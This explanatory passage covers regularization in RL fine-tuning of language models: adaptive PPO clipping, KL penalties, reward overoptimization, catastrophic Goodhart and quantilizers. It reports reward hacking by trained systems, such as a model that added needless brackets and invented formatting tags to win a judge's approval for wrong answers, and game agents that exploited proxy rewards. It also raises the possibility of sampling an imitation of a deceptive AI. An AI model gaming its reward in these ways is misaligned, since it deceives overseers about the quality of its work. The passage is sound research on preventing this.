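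Widening the clip also involves a trade-off. It permits larger changes to the policy but makes the direction of the update less reliable, because the policy moves further from the data that supports it. Tan and colleagues separated the size of the update from its direction by computing an update with a moderate clip and then multiplying the whole update by a constant. Choosing a constant above 1 shows confidence in the direction, and choosing one below 1 shows distrust. Tuning this constant improved on a heavily tuned PPO by 5% to 10% on two of three sets of tasks, but did not help on the third. The constant is another fixed setting, chosen by trying many values.

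### Should the clip vary?

Four proposals from 2026 adjust the clip during training, but they differ in when they allow a larger change. They are GAPO (Jia, Wang and colleagues, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*), ECHO (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, *ECHO*), PPO-DAZ3 (Mahmoud and Kaabouch, *Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO*) and APMPO (Huang, Shi and colleagues, *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning*).

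| Method | Source of the reward | When the clip is wider | Clip width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO | A program that marks answers | The answer is a rare success on a hard problem | 0.003 to 0.005 per token in one setup |
| ECHO | A majority vote among the model's own answers | The model is less confident in the answer | Between a set minimum and maximum |
| PPO-DAZ3 | A simulator | The policy is confident in the action, or the advantage is unusually large | 0.195 to 0.205 |
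| APMPO | A program that marks answers | The success rate in the batch is high | 0.2 to 0.4 |

GAPO starts from the observation that rare correct answers run into the clip first. When a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, that answer has a large advantage, so training raises its probability quickly until the clip stops it. Jia and colleagues show that, for a single problem with a limit on KL, the ideal density ratio grows exponentially with the advantage. They approximate this with a straight line:

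upper clip = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × (k − c)/(k − 1)

where c of the k attempts are correct. With a minimum of 0.003, a maximum of 0.005 and eight attempts, the clip is 0.005 for a single success, 0.0041 for four and 0.003 for eight. These figures apply to the average change per token (a word or part of a word), so they add up over a long answer. An answer of 1,000 tokens can become about 147 times as likely before it reaches a clip of 0.005, but only 20 times as likely with 0.003.

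On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a small Qwen model had a success rate of 17.9% with GAPO and 16.2% with a fixed clip that had the same maximum. GAPO did worse on the easier AMC competition, with 53.4% against 55.3%, which fits its design of favouring problems that the model rarely solves. Averages over six mathematics tests were almost equal, at 37.9% and 37.7%. To check that clipping was the cause, Jia and colleagues switched a model from the fixed clip to GAPO partway through training. The switched model kept a closer match between advantages and density ratios, and it solved more problems when given many attempts.

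ECHO has no program to mark answers, so the model answers each question 64 times and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. Early in training this vote is often wrong, and rewarding agreement makes the same wrong answer more common in the next vote. ECHO therefore tightens the clip for answers that end with high confidence, so that they cannot quickly dominate. Under the published formula, the clip never falls below the midpoint of its range, because confidence cannot exceed 1, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as approaching the minimum.

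Their ablation, which removed one component at a time, suggests that the adaptive clip helps modestly. For a Qwen model trained on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, removing the clip lowered the score on all five tests by 1.8 to 3.6 points. (The score is the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.) The true effect may also be about 3 points on the 2025 AIME after training on the 2024 AIME. They emphasise a much larger fall there, from 54.3 to 30.1, but their main results give the full method only 33.3.

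PPO-DAZ3 treats confidence in the opposite way. Mahmoud and Kaabouch score how strongly the policy prefers an action and how large its advantage is relative to the rest of the batch. They then widen the clip according to a weighted average of the two scores. Over three training runs per task, the results were mixed:

| Task | PPO | PPO-DAZ3 |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 19.6 | 123.3 |
| CartPole | 387.8 | 185.1 |
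| Acrobot (closer to zero is better) | −90.7 | −83.7 |

The clip differed from PPO's usual 0.2 by at most 0.005. Such a small change seems unlikely to multiply one score by six and halve another, so chance probably explains much of the difference. PPO's LunarLander scores had a standard deviation of 73 across the three runs.

APMPO divides the average reward in a batch by its standard deviation, and widens the upper clip as this ratio rises. When rewards are 0 or 1, the ratio depends only on the success rate. The upper clip is about 0.26 when 10% of answers are correct, 0.35 at 50% and 0.40 at 90%, so APMPO allows the largest changes when successes are common. GAPO allows them when successes are rare, although it compares problems, while APMPO compares whole batches. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, APMPO averaged 32.4% on mathematics tests, against 29.4% for GRPO. Most of that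 gain came from another part of the method, which changes how the objective averages over tokens. Several other ranges for the clip gave similar results.

The methods disagree partly because their rewards come from different sources. GAPO's reward comes from a marking program outside the model, so a rare success is informative as long as the program is right. ECHO's reward comes from the model's own answers, so high confidence is not independent support for the vote. PPO-DAZ3's reward comes from a simulator, so confidence does not carry the same risk of reinforcing itself. But GAPO and APMPO differ even though they use the same kind of reward. GAPO allows larger changes on answers from which the model has most to learn, while APMPO allows them when the feedback appears stable. The classical test compares an update's predicted gain with its measured gain, and none of these four methods does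 this.

### A wrong objective and a moving region

The classical test compares the local model with the measured score, and the measured score may be wrong. Suppose customers give higher ratings to a confident tone. The retailer's model predicts that a more confident chatbot will gain 2 points, and ratings rise by 2 points. The ratio of measured to predicted gain is 1, so the radius doubles, even if the answers have become worse.

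Sun and Nocedal's correction could in principle cover this kind of error, because their proof requires only that errors stay within known bounds, even if they don't average out. The retailer would need a bound on the gap between ratings and true quality for every answer the chatbot might give, and another on the error in the slope. If the ratings favour a confident tone strongly enough, those bounds are so wide that the guarantee barely limits where the chatbot ends up.

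In some of ECHO's results, the measured objective may have been wrong. After training on reading-comprehension and logic questions, one Qwen model's score on MATH-500 fell from 83.0 to 81.9, and a stronger model's fell from 91.6 to 89.2. Zhao and colleagues attribute such failures to votes that settled on wrong answers. A tighter clip slows the move towards a wrong consensus but does not change its direction.

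Trust regions also move, because TRPO and PPO measure each step from the latest policy, so limiting each step does not limit the total change. With PPO's usual clip, an answer can become 1.2 times as likely in each round without passing the clip. At that rate, an answer with a probability of one in a million can reach one half in 72 rounds. By then the chatbot may be far from any behaviour that people have checked. A KL anchor addresses this by measuring distance from one fixed policy throughout training.

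## What does a KL penalty assume about the reward it restrains?

A KL penalty does not depend on whether the reward is right. The protection it gives therefore varies with the errors in the reward, especially how large they can get and whether they are related to the quality of the answers.

### The objective and its solution

Write r(y) for the reward model's score for an answer y, and β for the caution coefficient. Training then tries to maximise

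average of r(y) under the new policy − β × KL(new policy, base policy)

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control from the 2000s. The best policy has a simple formula:

new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call the policy in this formula the target. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log Z + β log(target(y)/base(y)). Putting this into the objective turns it into

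β log Z − β × KL(new policy, target)

The first term does not depend on the new policy. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is the target.

The formula multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(score difference/β). Suppose an answer is a million times rarer than an ordinary one, and the reward model overrates it by 1.4 points. With β = 1, its odds rise only fourfold, so it stays very rare. With β = 0.1, they rise about 1.2 million times, so it becomes about as common as the ordinary answer.

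### Reward as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The base policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the ideal trained policy is the posterior. A smaller β gives the reward more weight as evidence.

Suppose 60% of people prefer "blot" to "salt", and the base policy gives both equally often. Reward models usually learn scores whose difference is the logarithm of the preference odds, so the difference here is log 1.5. With β = 1, the trained chatbot says "blot" 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it says "blot" 98% of the time. Saying it that often would be right if there were ten independent pieces of evidence, each favouring "blot" by 3 to 2. But the retailer has only one reward model, and if a confident tone swayed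 the people who trained it, the formula multiplies the resulting error in the score difference by ten.

The Bayesian reading also explains why a penalty can be useful even when the reward is perfect. Without a penalty, the best policy gives the top-scoring answer every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite studies of translation, summarization and code generation in which it made text less fluent and less varied. They concede that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β.

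A single β treats every score as equally reliable. Suppose an answer of 100 words and one of 3,000 words both score 2, but people have only compared answers of up to 300 words. The formula multiplies both base probabilities by the same factor, exp(2/β)/Z. If the long answer was rare, it stays equally rare relative to the short one, but its score gets no extra discount for being an extrapolation. Shrinkage would pull the less reliable estimate back further. The KL term doesn't do this, though a designer could build a similar adjustment into the reward.

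### A controller that aims for a distance

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this objective to train GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They wanted the penalty to keep the model's text varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In some tasks, people judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty kept it coherent and on topic.

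Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL:

error = (KL − target KL)/target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 8 and the current KL is 12, the error of 0.5 is cut to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. If the KL stays that high, β doubles after 35 updates.

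This controller responds only to distance, so β does not depend on how often people agree about which answer is best. The researchers agreed with each other on the best of four answers only about 60% of the time, and with the hired labellers on judgements of sentiment 38% of the time. If the reward model's scores were pure noise, the controller would still lower β until the policy reached the target distance. Doubling every score would double the value at which β settles and leave the policy unchanged.

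The penalty also did not correct a possible bias in the human judgements. The trained summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers judged accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences.

They also addressed thin coverage by continuing to collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model on them. On one summarization task, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained with comparisons of only the original model's answers. New comparisons extend the range over which the reward model is reliable, so the policy can move further from the original model.

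### The rise and fall of true reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a policy moves away from its base. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy reward and the true reward.

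The proxy score kept rising while the true reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the true reward relative to the base policy:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the decline began later. Under the best-of-N formula, the true reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to the base policy's level at twice that d, which is four times the KL. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to that level at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The best-of-N formula, chosen from data up to N = 1,000, also predicted results up to N = 60,000.

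In these experiments, the KL penalty only made the true reward level off earlier; at any given KL, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues compared its effect to stopping training early, and warned that the finding could be sensitive to training settings.

Later experiments suggest that the penalty can do more than stop training early. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen models to follow instructions and used early stopping in every run, so a penalty that worked only by stopping training early should have added little. With a tuned KL penalty, a judge preferred the 3-billion-parameter model's answers to reference answers 52.8% of the time, up from 44.2% without it. The two smaller models gained 4 to 6 points.

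KL is also a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, and suggested that some of that KL may be unrelated to reward. For example, a chatbot that switches to British spelling moves away from its base policy, but its advice on removing stains gets no better or worse.

### When errors have heavy tails

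The chance of a very large error in the proxy reward determines whether a limit on KL also limits the damage. Kwa and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−kt) for every positive k.

Their Theorem 1 is that, if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with as small a KL as one likes. It can do this by giving extremely high-scoring answers a small probability. Suppose the new policy gives answers scoring above t a total probability of 10/t, and otherwise copies the base policy. This adds at least 10 to the average score, whatever t is. The table shows the KL when the base policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, and when its scores are normal with a standard deviation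 of 1.

| Cut-off t | New probability of exceeding t | KL with the heavy tail | KL with normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 50,000 |

With the heavy tail, the probability the policy must add to rare answers shrinks faster than the KL penalty for each one grows, so the total penalty falls towards zero. With normal scores, extreme answers are so rare that the total penalty rises.

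Theorem 3 extends the result to language models, which build an answer one token at a time and receive a score for the finished text. If the true reward is not itself heavy-tailed, keeping the KL near zero leaves the average true reward almost the same as under the base policy, even though the proxy can rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Theorem 4 covers a more favourable case, in which the error and the true reward are independent, neither is heavy-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. The true reward of the best policy then rises without limit as β is lowered towards zero. Under these conditions, a designer can get more true reward by weakening the penalty.

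Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. It is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose true quality is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality and are zero for all other answers. The highest scores then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores cannot raise average quality above 1.

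They also tested two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B looked roughly normally distributed, as did Pythia's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling scored too highly. The best one they found was so unlikely under the chatbot that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35, yet would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. If scores were normally distributed, a policy with the same KL could raise its average by about five standard deviations.

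These tests make heavy tails less likely in the two models but cannot rule them out. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the researchers measured the scores rather than the errors. They also say that their low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training might never find them. Capping the reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it could create another error where the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a share-trading system with capped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

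A KL target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, may not help if reward errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits add more KL, so the system has to reduce KL elsewhere to stay on target. Once exploits bring in most of the reward, the system loses less reward by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall back towards the base policy's than by exploiting the reward model less often.

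According to these results, true reward in the 2022 curves should have kept rising if reward-model errors were independent of quality and had light tails. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because the errors depended on quality. Answers that the proxy greatly overrates may have features that lower their true reward. In that case, a developer could not tell from the size of the errors alone how far the policy can safely move.

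### Which training recipes still use the penalty?

Many training recipes that use a program to check answers have dropped the KL penalty. In Lambert's *Lecture 10* (2026), the main justification is that rewards from such checks are much less prone to over-optimization than those from learned reward models.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, removes the KL term from training on mathematics, science and code "to accelerate RL improvement". *Tmax* (2026) describes a recipe for training models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. Lambert, who worked on it, reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has none. Ackermann and colleagues list a 2025 Kimi report among those that kept the penalty for stability, but Lambert says the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference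 policy.

Some recipes keep a weak or temporary penalty. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains a model to write database queries with β at 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Without any penalty, the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stopped improving sooner. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.1 in almost all its applications.

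A coefficient as small as 0.005 hardly restrains the policy that training approaches. If a correct query earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, the formula would multiply the odds of a correct query by e²⁰⁰. The penalty matters in *ReToolSQL* because it slows the early loss of variety, but it would do little to stop the model from exploiting a faulty checker.

Lambert says that regularization has moved towards limiting a different kind of drift. When a model takes dozens of turns to complete a task, the policy in training can differ from the version that generated the data. Part of the difference arises because one software system generates the answers and another computes the updates. *GLM-5* ignores a token if its probabilities in the two systems differ by more than a factor of two. Like a trust region, this limits only the most recent drift.

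Reinforcement learning may stay fairly close to the base policy even without a KL penalty. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach ones with a low KL from the original. But that tendency would not protect a model from a checker that accepts wrong answers close to those the model usually gives.

A reward can also be unreliable when a program checks the solution. *Tmax* had the checking programs for its tasks inspected by a language model, which marked 76.4% of them as too weak to enforce a correct solution. Repairing the tasks raised the trained model's score on one benchmark from 59.8% to 65.6%, probably because it left fewer shortcuts to learn. These results support improving the checker before relying on a KL penalty, and they weaken the case for dropping the penalty just because a program gives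 the reward.

### Moving the anchor

A KL penalty limits the total change in a policy only if the reference policy stays fixed. When developers use a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning as the reference, an option that Lambert mentions, the penalty no longer covers the change made before that checkpoint.

Ackermann and colleagues show how repeatedly resetting the reference policy weakens the penalty. The first stage multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. If the resulting policy becomes the new reference, the second stage multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k stages the total factor is exp(kr/β), the same as for a single stage with coefficient β/k. Five stages at β = 0.3 thus have the same ideal policy as one stage at 0.06. In the Bayesian reading, the developers have counted the same reward model's evidence five times. With enough stages, the policy can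 come close to maximizing the reward, even though every stage has a sizeable penalty.

Loosening the penalty by resetting the reference can still give better results in practice. On a summarization task where another reward model served as the ground truth, resetting raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two other models gained 8 and 16 points, and the fourth lost half a point. Neither a weaker fixed penalty nor one that weakened on the equivalent schedule matched this. The formula describes only the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion, so the benefit must come from the path that training takes. These experiments used a fixed number of steps and a known measure of success. Without such a measure, a developer who keeps resetting has no comparable way to tell when to stop.

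### Penalizing steep rewards instead of distance

Ackermann and colleagues think resets help because long training within each stage moves the policy into flatter regions of the reward, where small changes to the model barely change the score. Exploits often depend on exact details. For example, a model they trained against a language-model judge learned to add unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags, which earned high scores for wrong answers. Their alternative, *gradient regularization*, penalizes steepness directly and needs no reference policy.

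The gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the reward fastest, and its length measures how steep the reward is. Each update computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it and computes it again. The difference between the two gradients shows which changes would make the reward steeper, and the update steers away from them. This adds about 0.09 seconds to an update that otherwise takes 0.06 seconds, but generating the answers takes over 7 seconds.

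They compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved.

| Source of reward | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Checking program | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
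| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The larger model solved 37.5% before training, so training it against the judge with no penalty made it much worse. The KL penalty prevented that decline, but it lowered the smaller model's score when a program checked the answers. The comparison may understate the KL penalty's potential, because the researchers did not tune its strength for these problems. They did tune it in their instruction-following experiments, and gradient regularization still did better at all three model sizes. But when they repeated the whole process with different reward models, resetting the reference did slightly better with the most accurate one.

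Gradient regularization assumes that errors lie where the proxy reward is steep, rather than far from the base policy. The mathematical argument for it also requires the true reward to change smoothly, which is doubtful for math problems, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could encourage reward hacking if the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region. A reward model that overrates every confident answer by the same amount would have such a region, and a low gradient there would not mean that the reward was accurate.

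## What can a quantilizer guarantee when the hidden cost is unknown?

A quantilizer limits the damage from errors in the score without assuming anything about which answers are overrated. The designer only needs to know that answers are never better than their scores, and how much the scores overrate the base policy's answers on average. Jessica Taylor proposed the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her paper.

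### The limit on hidden cost

A *q-quantilizer* picks at random from the base policy's best-scoring answers, taking the top fraction q by probability rather than by number of answers. Suppose the chatbot's base policy gives the top-scoring answer to the wine question 4% of the time, the second 3% and the third 8%. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer gives the first answer 40% of the time, the second 30% and the third the remaining 30%. It never gives any other answer. With q = 1, it imitates the base policy. When q is close enough to 0, it always picks the best-scoring answer that the base policy could give.

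The *hidden cost* of an answer is its score minus its true reward. Write D(a) for the probability of answer a under the base policy, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and C(a) for its hidden cost. The proof takes two lines:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every answer a

sum of Q(a) × C(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) × C(a)

The second line follows because C(a) is never negative. The last sum is the base policy's average hidden cost, k, so a 0.1-quantilizer has an average hidden cost of at most 10k, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100k.

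An older idea, the economist Herbert Simon's *satisficer*, accepts the first option that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with a 99.9% chance of success. A satisficer with this goal would accept a plan to make as many paper clips as physically possible if it considered that plan first. A quantilizer could also choose that plan, but only rarely if the plan is rare under the base policy.

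### Why no other policy guarantees more

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best choice when the designer knows only k. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a general form of the argument, which starts from the worst case for any other policy. Suppose the policy's highest density ratio is t, and the answer with that ratio has base probability D. As far as the designer knows, all of the hidden cost could come from this one answer, in which case its cost would be k/D. The policy gives this answer with probability tD, so the policy's average hidden cost would be tk.

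The worst case therefore depends only on the highest density ratio. Among policies with no ratio above t, the quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest average score. It gives the top-scoring answers t times their base probability until the probabilities add up to one.

A system that always picks a single action loses this protection. If the base policy chooses that action one time in a million, the guarantee allows a hidden cost of up to a million times k. If the actions form a continuous range, such as steering angles, each exact angle usually has zero probability under the base policy, and the possible cost has no limit. Carey points out that this also applies to methods that score each action partly on how usual it is and then pick the action with the best total.

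### Choosing the fraction

A small q raises the average score but allows more hidden cost. Suppose that scores under the base policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has scores from 1 − q to 1, which average 1 − q/2. Subtracting the largest possible hidden cost gives

guaranteed value = 1 − q/2 − k/q

Setting the derivative to zero gives −1/2 + k/q² = 0, so the best q is √(2k), or 1 if that is smaller.

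| Base policy's hidden cost k | Best q | Guaranteed value | Value of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.495 |
| 0.045 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.455 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The less the retailer trusts the base policy, the closer the quantilizer should stay to it, because k includes only the harm that the score misses. If the base policy often recommends bleach and the score marks bleach down, the quantilizer drops those answers and k is unaffected. But if the score misses the harm, the harmful answers may all rank near the top, and a small q would then make them much more common.

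Demski and Garrabrant describe another way to choose the fraction q, which is to divide the average error by the level of risk the designer will accept. With an error of 0.005 and an acceptable risk of 0.05, this also gives q = 0.1. If the error is four times as large, their rule raises q to 0.4, while maximizing the guaranteed value raises it only to 0.2. Maximizing the guaranteed value allows more risk when reducing the risk would lower the score a lot.

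Both rules need a value for k, and guessing too low is worse than guessing too high. Suppose the retailer believes k is 0.005 and sets q to 0.1, but k is really 0.05. The guaranteed value is then 0.45, the same as imitation, when the right q would have guaranteed 0.68. If the retailer instead believes k is 0.05 when it is really 0.005, the guarantee falls only from 0.90 to 0.83.

The retailer could estimate k by visiting customers who followed the base policy's advice. If it finds no hidden cost in 1,000 visits, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the answers have one. When the worst possible cost is 1, k is then at most 0.003, and the best q for that value is about 0.08. When the worst possible cost is 100, k could be as high as 0.3, and the best q is 0.77. So the retailer still needs to know how bad an answer could be, and it can learn little from ordinary checks about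 disasters that happen once in a million times. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open whether the system could set its own threshold as it learns.

### Best-of-N as a rough quantilizer

Best-of-N sampling has a density ratio of at most N, so its worst-case hidden cost is N times k, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The quantilizer gets a higher average score because it reaches that ratio across the top 1/N of answers, while best-of-N reaches it only for the very top ones.

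*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that a best-of-N answer beats a fresh answer from the base policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 91% for N = 10. A 0.1-quantilizer's answer beats a fresh one 95% of the time if ties are negligible. The paper also shows that the formula Gao and colleagues used for the KL of best-of-N is only an upper limit. If the base policy outputs "blot" and "salt" equally often, no policy can have a KL from it above 0.69, but the formula gives 1.8 for N = 16.

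With evenly spread scores and no ties, the comparison looks like this:

| Method | Highest density ratio | KL | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.95 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.875 |

The quantilizer does better than best-of-N for a given highest ratio but worse for a given KL. If the retailer knows only that k is 0.005, the guarantee depends on the highest ratio, not the KL. The best guarantee from best-of-N is then 0.86, at N = 13, compared with 0.90 from the quantilizer.

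*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) covers the case where KL is the right measure. The soft version chooses at random among n draws, favouring high scores, while plain best-of-n always keeps the top draw. As n grows, the soft version's KL distance from the ideal KL-penalized policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In one example, plain best-of-n earned well below the best reward available for its KL until n was about 50.

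The retailer can approximate the quantilizer more closely by drawing 100 answers from the base policy and picking one at random from the 10 with the highest scores. Each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, so no answer can become more than 10 times as likely as under the base policy. The average score is about 0.946, close to the exact quantilizer's 0.95, but the method needs ten times as many draws as best-of-10.

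### When answers can be better than their scores

So far, the hidden part of the reward has only been a cost. Carey drops this restriction by writing the true reward as the score plus a *hidden reward*, which can be positive or negative. In what Carey calls a *robust reward problem*, the designer knows the score, has demonstrations from the base policy, and knows that the average hidden reward in those demonstrations is at least −k. A teacher may leave things out of the instructions, on this view, as long as the demonstrations make up for them. The best strategy depends on which hidden rewards are possible:

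| Possible hidden reward | Best strategy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| At most c, with no lower limit | Quantilize | Quantilizer's average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −m, with no upper limit | Optimize or imitate | The larger of top score − m and average base score − k |
| No limit either way | Imitate | Average base score − k |

The extra term in the first row accounts for hidden benefits that the quantilizer may lose. Suppose some base-policy answers tell customers to test a treatment on an out-of-sight patch of carpet, and the score gives no credit for this. The quantilizer may drop those answers and keep others with hidden costs that the benefits used to offset. With evenly spread scores and k = 0.005, allowing hidden benefits of up to 0.1 raises the best q from 0.1 to 0.46 and lowers the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.64. Once hidden benefits can reach 0.495, imitating the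 base policy is best.

In the second row, hidden losses can't exceed m. With the same scores, optimizing (always choosing the top-scoring answer) guarantees more than imitation when m is below 0.505. A limit on losses can also favor optimizing when there are no hidden benefits. For example, if k is 0.005 and no answer can have a hidden cost above 0.1, optimizing guarantees at least as much as the best quantilizer.

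When hidden rewards have no limit in either direction, any change to the base policy could be disastrous. For example, a base policy might give "blot" and "salt" equally often, while a new policy gives "blot" 90% of the time. If "blot" has a hidden reward of −100 and "salt" one of +100, the average hidden reward is 0 under the base policy and −80 under the new one. Larger hidden rewards would increase this loss without limit. Quantilizing therefore suits tasks where people's ordinary behaviour has no large benefits that the score leaves out.

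### Experiments in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three video games and simulations with deliberately poor proxy rewards. Each quantilizer was a neural network that imitated only the best-scoring fraction of recorded human attempts. Carey compared it with a network that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning system trained on the proxy.

| Task | Recorded attempts | Proxy reward | What the optimizer did |
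|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | The score in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizer in all three tasks. Only one, with q = 0.01 in Hopper, clearly beat imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These results are evidence against optimizing hard for a bad proxy, but give little reason to prefer quantilizing to imitating people.

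The experiments were also a weak test of the theory. The guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where the hidden reward could not be positive. In that game, a smaller q did not clearly raise even the proxy score. The networks learned from a sample of the base policy, so they could only approximate the quantilizer. With 380 games, the top 1% gave them only about four games to learn from.

Carey notes that researchers rediscovered quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned model of the world. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) applies a similar filter to a fixed dataset. The method estimates the base policy and the value of each action. In each situation, it samples 100 actions from the estimated policy to set a value threshold, and imitates only the recorded actions whose estimated value is above it.

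### Finding a base policy worth trusting

Taylor and colleagues see the main problem as finding a base policy that is safe to sample from but whose top 1% of actions will probably solve the task. These two requirements conflict when the task is hard. If people find a working plan by chance once in a million attempts, q must be about one in a million for the quantilizer to be likely to find one, and the guarantee then limits the expected hidden cost only to a million times that of the base policy.

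A language model that has learned to imitate people could serve as the base policy. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking such a model how a good and capable person would carry out the task, drawing many answers and keeping the best. But the model may imitate someone who only seems good. Drawing more answers also raises the chance that one comes from an unusual source, such as an imitation of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

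A commenter replied that quantilizers were never meant to make such models safer, only to be safer than other kinds of optimizer when the imitated behaviour is safe and the task needs little filtering. This fits the mathematics, since the guarantee is only relative to the base policy. So k has to describe the imitating model, not the people it learned from. If people do something disastrous once in a billion times and the model does it once in a thousand, checks on the people are no use for judging how safe the quantilizer is.

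Another commenter proposed training the model on the system's outputs so that its ordinary work gradually improves. Repeated quantilizing weakens the guarantee, just as resetting the reference policy weakens a KL penalty. If each round took the top tenth of the previous round's answers, the guarantee after five rounds would allow up to 100,000 times the original hidden cost.

### Repeated decisions

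According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make many decisions in a row. Suppose a trading system's base policy buys or sells with equal probability each hour, and the score slightly favours buying. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 will buy every time. Each purchase is only twice as likely as before, but 20 purchases in a row, which the base policy would make about once in a million runs, are now certain. If such a run crashes the market, the guarantee for each separate decision gives almost no protection.

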